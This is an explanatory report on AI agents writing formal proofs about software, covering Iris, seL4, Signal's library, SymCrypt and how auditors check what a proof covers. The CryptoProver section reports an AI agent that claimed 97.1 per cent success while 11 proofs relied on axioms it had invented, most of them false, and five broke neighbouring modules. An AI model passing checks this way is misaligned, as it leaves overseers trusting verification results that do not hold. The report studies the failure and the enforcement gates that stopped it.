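Kan and colleagues tested their agent mainly on Iris, a large Rocq library that extends separation logic to programs whose parts run at the same time. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79 per cent on the first attempt and none with more than 28 retries. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries, including the code for locks, and all 318 theorems in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang theorems.

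Iris is public, so the model may well have seen its proofs in training. Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and the project's history, and they report that its proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can still reproduce the idea of a proof it saw in training and write it out differently. The same doubt applies to the seL4 results from He and colleagues. They kept three parts of seL4 out of their own training data and still proved about 70 per cent of the theorems there, but the company that built the underlying model may already have trained it on those parts.

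A smaller experiment is better evidence. Volunteers are moving Iris from Rocq to Lean, and the agent proved all 72 lemmas in three files the volunteers hadn't reached, 90 per cent of them on the first attempt. The model couldn't have memorised Lean proofs of these lemmas because none existed, though it could have learned from the Rocq versions.

| Method | Theorems | Proved | What the model had besides the statement |
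|---|---|---|---|
| Selene with GPT-4 | 340 from seL4 | 27% | The files the theorem depends on |
| AutoReal-Prover | 660 from seL4 | 52% | The lemmas and definitions the human proof used |
| Step-by-step search | About 2,800 from seL4 | 78% | Training on other seL4 proofs, Isabelle's response to every step |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 4,257 from Iris | 100% | The rest of the project, error messages |

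All four experiments tested single theorems inside a development that people had already designed. The Iris developers had chosen the definitions, found the invariants and broken the main results into 4,257 pieces small enough to prove separately. In the example with run(0, s), they would already have written the general lemma about every t. So the perfect score is strong evidence that an agent can fill in the proofs of a well-designed development, but much weaker evidence that it could design one.

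### Writing the code and the proof together

Some researchers use *vericoding* to mean having a model write a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. On the VERINA tasks in 2025, even the best model rarely completed the proof.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, is a related but much larger exercise. It uses *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof written in Rocq. For each of the book's 1,276 statements, AI agents had to write a Lean version and prove that it means the same as the original. The equivalence needs proof because the two languages treat some basic notions differently.

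A program derives each of the 1,276 specifications from the Rocq text, so nobody had to write them. The same idea could work for any job in which new code must behave like old code, such as translating a program or making it faster. It helps less when the operator wants the gateway to do something new, because there is no old code to compare with.

The agents completed 1,237 statements, or 97 per cent, without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand and claims a 350-fold speed-up. The 97 per cent completion rate is more informative than the speed-up, because the 15 hours don't include building the tools and the estimate for this textbook is based on the productivity of projects such as seL4 and CompCert.

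### Where agents still fail

The agents did badly when they had to handle many dependent statements at once. Over 90 per cent of the statements in the textbook build on earlier ones, and some depend on as many as 61. When Theorem Labs asked a model to translate and prove a statement together with everything it depends on, each extra dependency cut successes by about two-thirds. At that rate, five more dependencies make success roughly 240 times rarer. No attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded.

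Theorem Labs worked around this with modules. It gave the agent the earlier statements with their finished translations and proofs, so the agent only had to translate and prove the new one.

In seL4, the chains of lemmas run through many files, and finding the right lemma is itself difficult. In a sample of He and colleagues' failed searches, 60 per cent of the steps that Isabelle rejected cited a lemma that didn't exist. About 72 per cent of the failed searches with a recorded depth got more than 30 steps into a proof before the budget ran out.

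*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to keyword search, which finds lemmas with similar wording when the agent needs one that fits the current goal. Its system instead looks for earlier proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way from step to step. It improved on previous methods by up to 26 percentage points, mostly with weak models such as GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that better models alone may not be enough for large projects. The Iris result is evidence against this when experts have already laid out the chain of lemmas, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent has to lay out the chain itself.

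Stronger models are better at long proofs. On 40 short lemmas from Iris, the open model Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.7, though it took about seven times as long. Kimi often failed when a proof needed more than about fifty lines, while Opus wrote correct proofs of over two hundred lines.

None of these tests shows much about whether agents can find invariants, because the statements they are given to prove already contain them. In the example, the rejected goal nearly stated the missing lemma. But every operation in an operating-system kernel must preserve the kernel's invariants, and when the proof for one operation fails, the failure gives little hint of how to change an invariant without breaking the proofs for the others. Working that out was the laborious part of changing seL4's reply permissions.

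Agents also write clumsy proofs. The program from He and colleagues took 29 steps to prove a theorem about seL4's fault handler that a person had proved with a single command, because it didn't use suitable existing lemmas. Opus's first drafts in Iris often listed every case separately, including long runs of trivial ones, and such a proof can break when someone adds or reorders cases. Kan and colleagues have a second agent tidy each accepted proof, then run the proof checker again. In one example, the tidied proof was about as short as the expert's. An agent can easily repair a clumsy proof, but a person trying to find out why an invariant failed will have trouble reading it.

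### What the computing costs

The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. The slowest proof in the study, for a theorem in reglang, took 5.8 hours. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription instead of paying for each request, so the computing cost is unclear.

He and colleagues report that the search cost about $4.10 per theorem when they used a commercial model in place of their own. Trying all 29,125 theorems in their seL4 dataset once would cost about $120,000, less than the seL4 team paid for one person-year. But the best version with a commercial model proved only 52 per cent of a sample of 200, and the theorems it missed would still need an expert. Their own model, which they ran on six graphics chips, proved 70 per cent. In the main experiment, 58 per cent of the proofs the program found took no more than ten minutes each, though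 a few very slow ones raised the average to more than two hours.

A large share of the computing goes into failed and duplicate attempts. Theorem Labs' models wrote about 7 million lines of Rocq proof, but keeping one proof per statement leaves roughly 215,000 lines. Even so, if the lemmas already exist, computing now costs little compared with an expert's salary. The remaining human work is deciding which statements to prove.

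### Reasoning about contracts without a proof checker

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, gain a great deal of scale by doing without a proof checker. Their system uses contracts, but a language model writes them in ordinary language and judges whether the code meets them:

- Starting from the top of the program, the model writes a contract for each function, based largely on what the functions that call it need.
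- It goes through the function a few lines at a time and works out what must be true after each part.
- If the result doesn't satisfy the contract, the system writes test inputs for the whole program and reports a bug only if one of them triggers it.

One example is a C compiler that Claude wrote for Anthropic. To save time, its function for recognising C keywords immediately rejects any word whose first character isn't on a list of 16. The list omits "n", so the function misses "nullptr". A contract based on the function's own code repeated the mistake. Another, based on the function's callers, exposed the bug because it required the function to recognise every keyword.

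The system worked through programs of 11,000 to 143,000 lines within two days and found 522 new bugs in code the developers had already tested. The largest program is about sixteen times the size of the C code in the first seL4 proof.

A bug report from this system is trustworthy because a test has triggered the bug, but the absence of a report is much weaker evidence than a proof. In a preliminary experiment, a model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6 per cent. If a conclusion depended on a hundred such judgements and the errors were independent, they would all be right only about a quarter of the time. The system also can't handle code whose parts run at the same time.

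OSFoundry, whose agents wrote an operating system from a specification, makes a similar trade-off. Each module has a contract that includes its rules for locks, but the evidence that the code obeys the contract comes from tests and from reviews by other agents. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind AutoReal-Prover) report that OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 11 tasks that involved fixing bugs in Linux. Contracts evidently help agents write better code even without proofs. But tests can miss a mistake that a proof would expose, as they did with CertiKOS's ticket lock.

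For the tens of millions of lines in the conventional stack, finding 522 bugs in a few days is more useful than a proof that nobody can finish. The lack of a proof does matter for a confining core, because an attacker could defeat it by exploiting a single mistake.

### Kleppmann's prediction and ARIA's change of plan

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification ordinary practice in software engineering. He argued that for most software, a proof costs more than the bugs it would prevent. AI lowers that cost and also makes proofs more necessary, because people can't review all the code that AI writes. Specialists still had to guide the models at the time, but he expected proving to be fully automated within a few years. After that, the hard part would be writing specifications, and eventually persuading engineers to change their habits.

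Seven months later, the Iris result confirmed the prediction about automation, at least for lemmas that experts had already stated. The prediction about ordinary practice is harder to assess, because most of these experiments redo proofs that people had already finished. AI-assisted proofs for the messaging app Signal and Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt are a start toward ordinary use. Kleppmann points out that much of the harm from bugs falls on users rather than developers. Cheap proofs don't change that, so many developers may not bother with them unless customers or regulators ask for them.

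ARIA has put money behind a similar expectation. *Safeguarded AI*, written in May 2026 by its programme director, Nora Ammann, explains why the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for "fleets of AI agents" that produce verified software and designs. General models had improved faster than ARIA expected. The agency had also lost confidence that countries would soon agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers, so it now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

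The evidence for dropping specialised training is mixed. A small trained model from He and colleagues beat a much larger general one on seL4, while Kan and colleagues' agent needed no special training. The case for better tools is stronger. Ammann argues that existing proof software suits people rather than thousands of agents working in parallel, and both teams ran into its limits. In one part of seL4, a single proof step takes Isabelle over a minute, so He and colleagues had to build a way to avoid repeating work. Kan and colleagues had to forbid their agent from compiling the project, because a badly chosen command leaves behind files that spoil every later attempt. ARIA wants each agent to work on its own copy, in a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof and rechecks only what a change affects.

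Agents can work in parallel only after someone has settled the statements that connect the pieces. For lf-lean, those statements came from the textbook. Ammann's own ranking of goals goes from isolated lemmas to verified components to codebases that stay verified while people change them. On that scale, the Iris result is a very large number of isolated lemmas. A harder test would be to give an agent the code of a confining core and a page of integrity rules, let it find the invariants itself, and see whether it can keep the proof valid through a year of changes.

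## AI-assisted proofs of software in use

In 2026 a few teams used AI agents to write proofs about code that millions of people run, nearly all of it cryptography. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code goes furthest, with proofs about the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

### From Signal's promises to machine instructions

Signal keeps changing its keys. In a simplified version, two phones share a secret k₁. Each phone uses k₁ to compute the key for the first message and the next secret, k₂ = H(k₁), and then deletes k₁. The function H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies a phone's memory when it holds k₃ can work out k₄ but not k₂, so earlier messages stay secret, which cryptographers call *forward secrecy*. The phones also provide *post-compromise security* by regularly mixing new random secrets into the chain, which shuts out a thief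 who no longer has access to the phone.

Researchers usually prove such properties about the design. Suppose a programmer keeps a copy of k₁ in case a message arrives late, and forgets to delete it. The proof about the design is still valid, but the thief can read old messages. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the DeepMind researchers think real vulnerabilities often go unnoticed in this gap between design and implementation.

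They therefore reasoned about the compiled program. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that they took version 0.105.4 of Signal's library, libsignal, and a companion library called spqr, and compiled both with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. The proof connects several levels:

- At the bottom is a description in Lean of what each Arm instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and of how a Linux process behaves.
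- A proof shows that the program's instructions, run on that processor, do what a mathematical description of the code allows. In the simplified example, it would show that one step of the code replaces k₁ with H(k₁) and keeps no copy.
- Another proof shows that any program that fits the mathematical description has the security property, such as forward secrecy.
- The basic cryptographic functions, such as H, appear only as contracts and assumptions. The theorems take for granted that nobody can reverse them.

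The result is ten theorems about conversations between two people, covering the first key exchange, later key changes, and what an attacker can learn after a temporary break-in. The proof runs from the security property down to the instructions, so a mistake in the descriptions between them can't make a theorem false. The same is true of the layers of CertiKOS.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports just over 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the reasoning about the instructions, or about 6.5 million in total. The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over six million" in its text but "over three million" in the page's summary for search engines. The larger number is probably right, since it agrees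 with the breakdown. The smaller may date from an earlier stage of the work or count only some of the lines.

### What people had to read and trust

Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read all 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust the specification and machine description, which total about 26,000 lines according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is 0.4 per cent of the total, but still a lot to get right. The mC2 kernel's theorem depends on about 1,400 such lines.

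Researchers and several AI models wrote the security specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents also drafted the description of the processor, where a mistake could matter as much as one in a security property. If the description listed an instruction as clearing 64 bits of memory when the real one clears only 32, the program could leave half of a key in memory even though the proof shows that it erases the whole key.

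After finishing the proofs, the agents audited them and flagged about 1 per cent of the 6.5 million lines, or about 65,000 lines, for people to look at. At a hundred lines an hour, one person would need about sixteen working weeks to read them. That is far less work than reading everything, but a reviewer who read only the flagged lines would miss any bad definition the agents had failed to flag.

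The team also reintroduced two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, into a separate copy of the code. For each bug, the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, since an agent can fail to prove something true. It shows that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs. The test doesn't show much about other kinds of mistake, because the team knew what it was looking for.

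The work took four weeks. Tom's Hardware compares this with "twenty years" for seL4, but the seL4 figure is in person-years. Head Topics' *Google DeepMind、Signalプロトコルの機械コードを数か月で形式的検証済み* names eight contributors and mentions others. Eight people working full-time for four weeks would be well under one person-year, not counting any earlier work on the framework. The team also had a head start, because Signal had already commissioned proofs about smaller parts of the code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of spqr that are rerun whenever an engineer changes the code, to detect changes that could make the program crash.

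Google called the method computationally demanding, but according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), it declined to disclose the computing cost. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether a bank or a hospital could afford to use the method.

### What the Signal theorems leave out

The theorems don't cover group chats, accounts used on several devices, leaks through timing and power consumption, or key generation. If a phone's random numbers are predictable, an attacker can guess the keys and read every message while all ten theorems remain true. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a faulty change to the OpenSSL library in the Debian operating system made keys guessable.

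The proof also doesn't cover the Signal app. DeepMind's researchers verified a Linux build with some scaffolding around it, whereas phones run other builds inside a much larger program. The researchers therefore overstated the result when they described the proof as reaching the exact code that runs on devices. They expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Tom's Hardware adds that the proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code in the app that copies messages before encryption. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the project didn't include its software, so some headlines about WhatsApp were wrong.

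Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the result gave the company "even greater confidence" in its code, though Signal has an interest in good news about its own library. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who has no such interest, called the work a good thing in a single line of *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). A reader of his blog asked who would read six million lines, but it is more useful to ask who will read the 26,000. Outsiders can do so because DeepMind has published the proofs.

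DeepMind's own researchers were fairly cautious. Chaudhuri told *Wired* that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could reach all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. He also objected to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to letting candidates set their own exam, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. According to the technical paper, most of the work went into specifications, and the team's main lesson was that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

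### SymCrypt: proofs about Rust code that programmers wrote

Microsoft's project is less spectacular but has been running for longer, and it gives a better idea of ordinary working conditions. Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows, from C to Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new code is verified. A Lean development of 237,000 lines covers 16,700 lines of Rust. The proofs show that the code is functionally correct and free of memory errors and *panics*, in which a Rust program stops with an error. Some of the verified code is already in use, and the rest is experimental.

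A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Because Rust restricts how data is shared, Aeneas can turn a function that changes a number in memory into a mathematical function that takes the old number and returns the new one. The Lean version has no pointers, so most of the reasoning about overlapping memory is unnecessary.

One of Ho and colleagues' examples calculates the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, for any x below 6,658. Division is slow, so the code multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits, which is the same as dividing by 2³² (4,294,967,296) and rounding down. The result, q, is 0 or 1, and the code returns x − 3,329·q. For x = 5,000, the product is 6,450,840,000, so q is 1 and the code returns 1,671, the correct remainder.

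The constant 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329 rounded up. If the programmer had rounded down to 1,290,167, the product for x = 3,329 would be 4,294,965,943, just short of 2³², so q would be 0 and the code would return 3,329 instead of 0. Every other permitted x would give the right answer, so a tester who tried a hundred values at random would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding the error. The proof would fail, because its postcondition covers all 6,658 permitted values.

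In the real example, Lean's automated commands complete the proof in two lines. Larger functions need loop invariants and lemmas, which the team has AI agents write. The researchers don't have to trust what the agents write to connect the code to the final theorem.

They do have to trust the formal version of the standard. The American standards agency NIST publishes its algorithms as pseudocode, and the team copies this into Lean almost line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two. The team also runs the Lean version on official test values and proves that it has expected properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. For two of the algorithms, a message occasionally fails to decrypt even when everybody follows the rules, and the team proved that this happens as rarely as the specifications claim.

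The trusted base also includes the Rust compiler, Aeneas, a second translation tool, and descriptions of special processor instructions that the team copied from manufacturers' manuals. AlphaProof Code starts from the compiled program, so it doesn't need to trust the compiler, but this approach took millions of lines. Ho and colleagues also leave timing leaks to other tools, which test the compiled code but don't prove anything about it.

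At the start of Ho and colleagues' project, verifying one layer of one algorithm took about six months. Now an agent can formalise, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues don't calculate a speed-up from these figures, because their tools improved along with the agents. I find their claim about maintenance more interesting, because repairs take up most of the effort in older proofs. They say agents do much of the tedious work of updating the proofs when the code changes or new versions of the tools come out. They base this on experience, though, and don't provide a record of repairs like the one the seL4 team kept.

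CyberScoop reports that Apple had already found a bug by verifying its own implementation of one of the same algorithms. The bug could have made forged iMessages look authentic. Apple couldn't verify every aspect of the code and still relies on conventional tests too.

### CryptoProver and the invented axioms

Sun and colleagues' work on their system, CryptoProver, gives the clearest account of what an unrestrained agent does. The system's main target was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. Three people had already verified the library in Verus over five months of focused work. Sun and colleagues removed the proofs, kept the code and specifications, and had Claude Code fill the 1,178 gaps.

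The agent ran for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452 and reported success on 97.1 per cent of the conditions. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, all but one of which were false. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke a neighbouring one.

The false axioms shared a fault, which a simplified example shows. Suppose an axiom states that r is the remainder of x divided by p, but doesn't require r to be the function's result. For x = 5 and p = 3, the remainder is 2, so the axiom implies that every number r equals 2, including 7. From 7 = 2, a verifier can prove anything, including that a broken program is correct.

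The agent's instructions not to invent axioms and not to break other modules were only in the prompt. A program enforced a third rule, that the agent must not change the specification it was proving, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions". Given a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had not lacked the ability. Every invented axiom the researchers traced came from a long session in which the agent had accumulated a lot of its own earlier output.

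The final system has eight such gates, which reject a round of work if, for example, the agent has added an axiom, edited a protected file or read the old proofs in the project's history. In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues also removed the internal specifications, so the agent had to write those too. Using Claude Fable 5, the agent finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99, and all 2,031 Verus checks passed.

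The $467 is not directly comparable to the fifteen person-months, which would cost about $175,000 at the seL4 team's rates, because the people who did the original work also produced the contracts that the agent started from. The model may also have seen the published proof in training, as with Iris.

The second library, RustCrypto's chacha20, is a better test in that respect because nobody had verified this encryption routine before CryptoProver did. People wrote the specification from the published internet standard, and the agent wrote the proofs. The proofs cover the portable version of the code, which runs on any processor, but not the faster versions for particular chips.

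Curve25519-dalek supplies the kind of building blocks that the AlphaProof Code theorems assume, but the two projects don't yet fit together. The curve25519-dalek proofs are about Rust source code and use Verus, while the AlphaProof Code proofs are about machine code and use Lean. Nobody has proved that their contracts agree at the interface between them.

### Signal Shot, the zkEVM pipeline and the new companies

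A public project called Signal Shot might eventually close that gap. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, started it in April 2026 with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2016 research agenda, is a leading figure. The project aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using Aeneas as the translator, and eventually the whole app. It has good tools but is still mostly a plan. Slides by Tegmark show a map of which functions in curve25519-dalek have been verified and a public list of open tasks. The project is organised more like an open-source project than a four-week sprint, which may suit long-term maintenance better.

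The Ethereum Foundation is supporting similar work on *zkEVMs*, programs that produce a short cryptographic proof that a batch of Ethereum transactions ran correctly. A bug could let someone prove a transaction that never happened, which puts money at risk. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes a pipeline from the company Runtime Verification that translates Rust into Lean, connects the translation to shared libraries of specifications and sends the unproved theorems to AI provers. Two of the theorems appear from their names to be about a number staying within its permitted limits. Proving theorems like these is useful, but verifying a zkEVM would require much more.

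In *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, Runtime Verification says its engineers sometimes rewrote a production function before verifying it, because the tools couldn't handle the original. The proof then applies to the rewritten function, so someone still has to show that the two versions behave alike or put the rewritten version into production.

One prover in this pipeline is Aleph, from the start-up Logical Intelligence. The company's best-known result, described on its page *Aleph prover*, is a set of 672 proofs of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. These proofs show skill at mathematics, but competition problems come with finished statements and involve no existing code. Another new company, &Truth, is more closely connected with software, because two of CryptoProver's authors work there.

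These groups overlap a good deal. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the CryptoProver paper, sits on the steering committee of a Lean library for computer science with Kohli, Chaudhuri and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Their enthusiasm for the approach shouldn't count as several independent opinions. Anyone can verify the proofs independently, though, by rerunning the checker.

### Why the proof-to-code ratio has stopped measuring cost

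| | AlphaProof Code | SymCrypt | CryptoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Two-person messaging in libsignal, with spqr, as machine code | 16,700 lines of Rust | curve25519-dalek and portable chacha20, in Rust |
| Property | Ten security theorems | Functional correctness, no memory errors or panics | Functional correctness |
| Main specification | Researchers and AI models; experts reviewed all of it | Researchers, with help from agents, following published standards | People, before the agent started |
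| Size | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | 237,000 lines of Lean | 2,031 Verus checks for curve25519-dalek |
| Time | Four weeks | At present about a week per algorithm, plus a few days of review | 11.4 hours for curve25519-dalek |

The number of lines of proof per line of code is not a reliable measure of the effort verification takes. SymCrypt has about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust, while the first seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C. HACL*, which also verifies cryptographic code, had about 3 lines for each line of C in 2017, counting the code itself. By this measure, SymCrypt would have taken about 40 per cent less effort than seL4 but more than four times as much as HACL*, even though an agent can now deal with a new algorithm in a week.

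The ratio was always a crude measure, and it was useful only because a person had to write each line. The seL4 team wrote 165,000 lines in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. At that speed, the 6.5 million lines about Signal would take over 430 person-years. That is not the amount of work saved, because a human team would have found a shorter proof or, more likely, settled for a weaker theorem. An agent has no reason to shorten a proof that the checker accepts, as the first drafts in Iris showed.

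Proof length still matters because a computer has to check the proof again after each change. But I would rather know how many trusted lines people must read, how long the review took and how much the computing cost. For AlphaProof Code, only the number of trusted lines is public. The top-level specification for seL4's first proof had 4,900 lines, so the amount people must read hasn't shrunk nearly as much as the amount they must write.

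### How much of this carries over to other software

Cryptography may be the best case for AI-written proofs because its standards are stable and mathematical, which also made it suitable for handwritten proofs. It also helps that most cryptographic routines take an input, calculate for a fixed number of rounds and return a result. To prevent timing leaks, programmers usually ensure that secret data never determines which instructions run, which leaves fewer paths for a proof to cover. Even in cryptography, the DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications.

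Drivers are much harder to verify. A driver controls its device by writing to particular memory addresses, which in Rust requires "unsafe" code, where the compiler's guarantees no longer hold. Aeneas supports little unsafe code and no concurrency, so people have to describe the unsupported functions by hand. Runtime Verification has so far worked only with safe code and suggests other tools for the rest. Starting from machine code, as DeepMind did, avoids the distinction between safe and unsafe Rust. But it doesn't supply device descriptions, and the lack of these has already hindered handwritten proofs about drivers.

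No standard defines what an *inference server*, the program that runs a language model for many users at once, should do. One natural property would be that each user gets the same answer as if nobody else were using the server. This is often false even when the server works as intended. The server groups requests so that the graphics chip can process them together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so rounding changes the result slightly. The specification therefore needs a property that allows these differences but still rules out sending one user's text to another, and I don't know of an agreed one.

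A little evidence comes from outside cryptography. Lean FRO reports that a 39,000-line proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains, took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five or six months without it. (A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that enforces rules like Rust's about which parts of a program may change data.) That speedup of about four or five times is based on an estimate, and it is much smaller than the cryptographic figures. Amazon is building a compiler for its Trainium AI chips with about 200,000 lines of Lean, although the description of the chip's instructions changes several times a week. If the team can keep its proofs valid through those changes, that will be better evidence for the conventional stack than more proofs of encryption routines would be. A complete proof from source program to machine code is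 still a long-term goal.

A confining core looks closer to libsignal than to an inference server. The file gate and the policy checker can handle one request at a time, and their integrity rule fits on a page. The Lean description of an Arm processor contains nothing specific to Signal, so another team could reuse it for a gate on an Arm server. However, DeepMind's theorems assume that Linux runs the program as described. That may be acceptable for a messaging library, but a confining core is supposed to hold even when Linux has bugs. The gate would need a verified kernel underneath, such as the 64-bit Arm version of seL4, whose proofs are in Isabelle. Somebody would have to translate those proofs into Lean or show that the Isabelle and Lean descriptions of the processor agree. Agents have done a similar translation, from Rocq to Lean, but only for a textbook.

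## Checking what a finished proof covers

Suppose a supplier offers the operator of the note-tidying agent a finished confining core and calls it "formally verified". The proof has a million lines, so nobody will read all of it to judge the claim. An auditor has to read the top-level theorem and its assumptions, and find the parts of the system that the theorem doesn't cover.

### The theorem and its assumptions

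The auditor starts with the final theorem as stated in the proof assistant, which may differ from the version in the product's brochure. The auditor should be able to restate it in one sentence that names the program, the property and the permitted inputs, for example "whatever requests the agent's programs send, no file outside the folders on list L changes". A theorem that only rules out memory errors would not guarantee that a payroll file outside those folders stays unchanged.

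A proof also applies only to particular versions and settings of the software. seL4's proofs don't cover running it on several processor cores at once, even though the code comes from the same project. The auditor also has to check how the theorem's terms are defined. If "changes" refers only to a file's contents, the theorem allows the agent to rename the payroll file.

The auditor next checks whether the assumptions in the theorem's statement can all hold at once, because assumptions that look harmless individually may contradict each other. If one line assumes that a folder holds at most 100 files and another, many pages later, assumes that it holds more than 1,000, no computer satisfies both and the theorem is true of any program. In a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one simple way to make a worthless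 proof look believable. The auditor can ask the supplier for one concrete machine state that satisfies every assumption, and have the proof assistant confirm it.

### Unfinished steps and added axioms

A proof can also rest on statements that nobody proved. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three, which are standard principles of mathematics. A step left unproved with "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom. The auditor searches for "sorry" in Isabelle and "Admitted" in Rocq. In Dafny or Verus, the auditor searches for terms such as "assume" and the markings that make the tool accept a function's contract without checking its code. CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms in a project with good tests and experienced supervisors, so this search is worth doing even when the supplier is honest.

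The security company Trail of Bits found a good example of what the list can reveal. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem mathematicians worked on for over 350 years. The trick uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the function is used to get one byte at an extremely distant position, its mathematical definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an optional command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved, so the "proof" could show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

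The proof checker had made no mistake. The proof relied on the usual three axioms and a fourth, that the compiled code had given the right answer. An auditor who ran the command that lists a proof's axioms would have seen the fourth one.

An added axiom isn't always a fault. The Signal theorems, for example, assume that nobody can reverse certain cryptographic functions, which no one knows how to prove. But somebody has to read each axiom and decide whether to believe it. Rute's rule of thumb is that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

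### The zlib case

After checking the axioms, the auditor looks for code that the product runs but the theorem doesn't cover. A compression library shows how much this can matter.

zlib is a widely used C library that makes data smaller and restores it. De Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted it to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. The result is called lean-zip. Its main theorem says that if you compress any data of less than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get exactly the original data back.

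This is a useful property, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. It therefore doesn't show that the data gets smaller or that other programs can read the compressed files. It also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor has produced, and an attacker will send other data. The project's test suite and its other proofs, about the compression format and its checksums, have to cover these gaps.

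*Fuzzing* means running a program on many random or deliberately damaged inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher gave lean-zip to a Claude agent for a weekend. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. It found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

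The headers in a ZIP file record the length of each compressed item. lean-zip's archive parser, which reads these headers, passed the recorded length on without comparing it with the size of the file. If a header gave a length of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. Nobody had proved any theorem about the parser, so the bug did not contradict any proved result.

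The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum in 64 bits, where the largest number is 2⁶⁴ − 1. When the header gave that number as the length, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then copied the file's contents past the end of them. An attacker can sometimes use such a *buffer overflow* to take over a program.

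The theorem is still true. It is about mathematical functions from lists of bytes to lists of bytes, and such functions never run out of memory or overwrite anything. The theorem applies to a running program only if the compiler and the runtime carry out those functions faithfully, and here they did not. De Moura writes in his slides that readers only need to trust Lean's small proof checker. This is nearly right for a theorem in mathematics, but anybody who runs a Lean program also trusts the runtime.

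The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which the post calls the remarkable result. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes, so they might have missed wrong output.

The overflow was reachable through the unverified parser, and a simple check of the stated length against the file's real size would have stopped both attacks. In a confining core, the parser's equivalent is the code that turns the agent's raw requests into the lists of names the gate expects, so similar checks there may be a useful precaution.

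### Where the bugs were in other verified systems

Two older studies examined more systems, with more effort, and found the same pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that each run on several computers at once. They read the code, listed each proof's assumptions, and tested them, for example by losing or repeating messages or stopping a computer halfway through a write.

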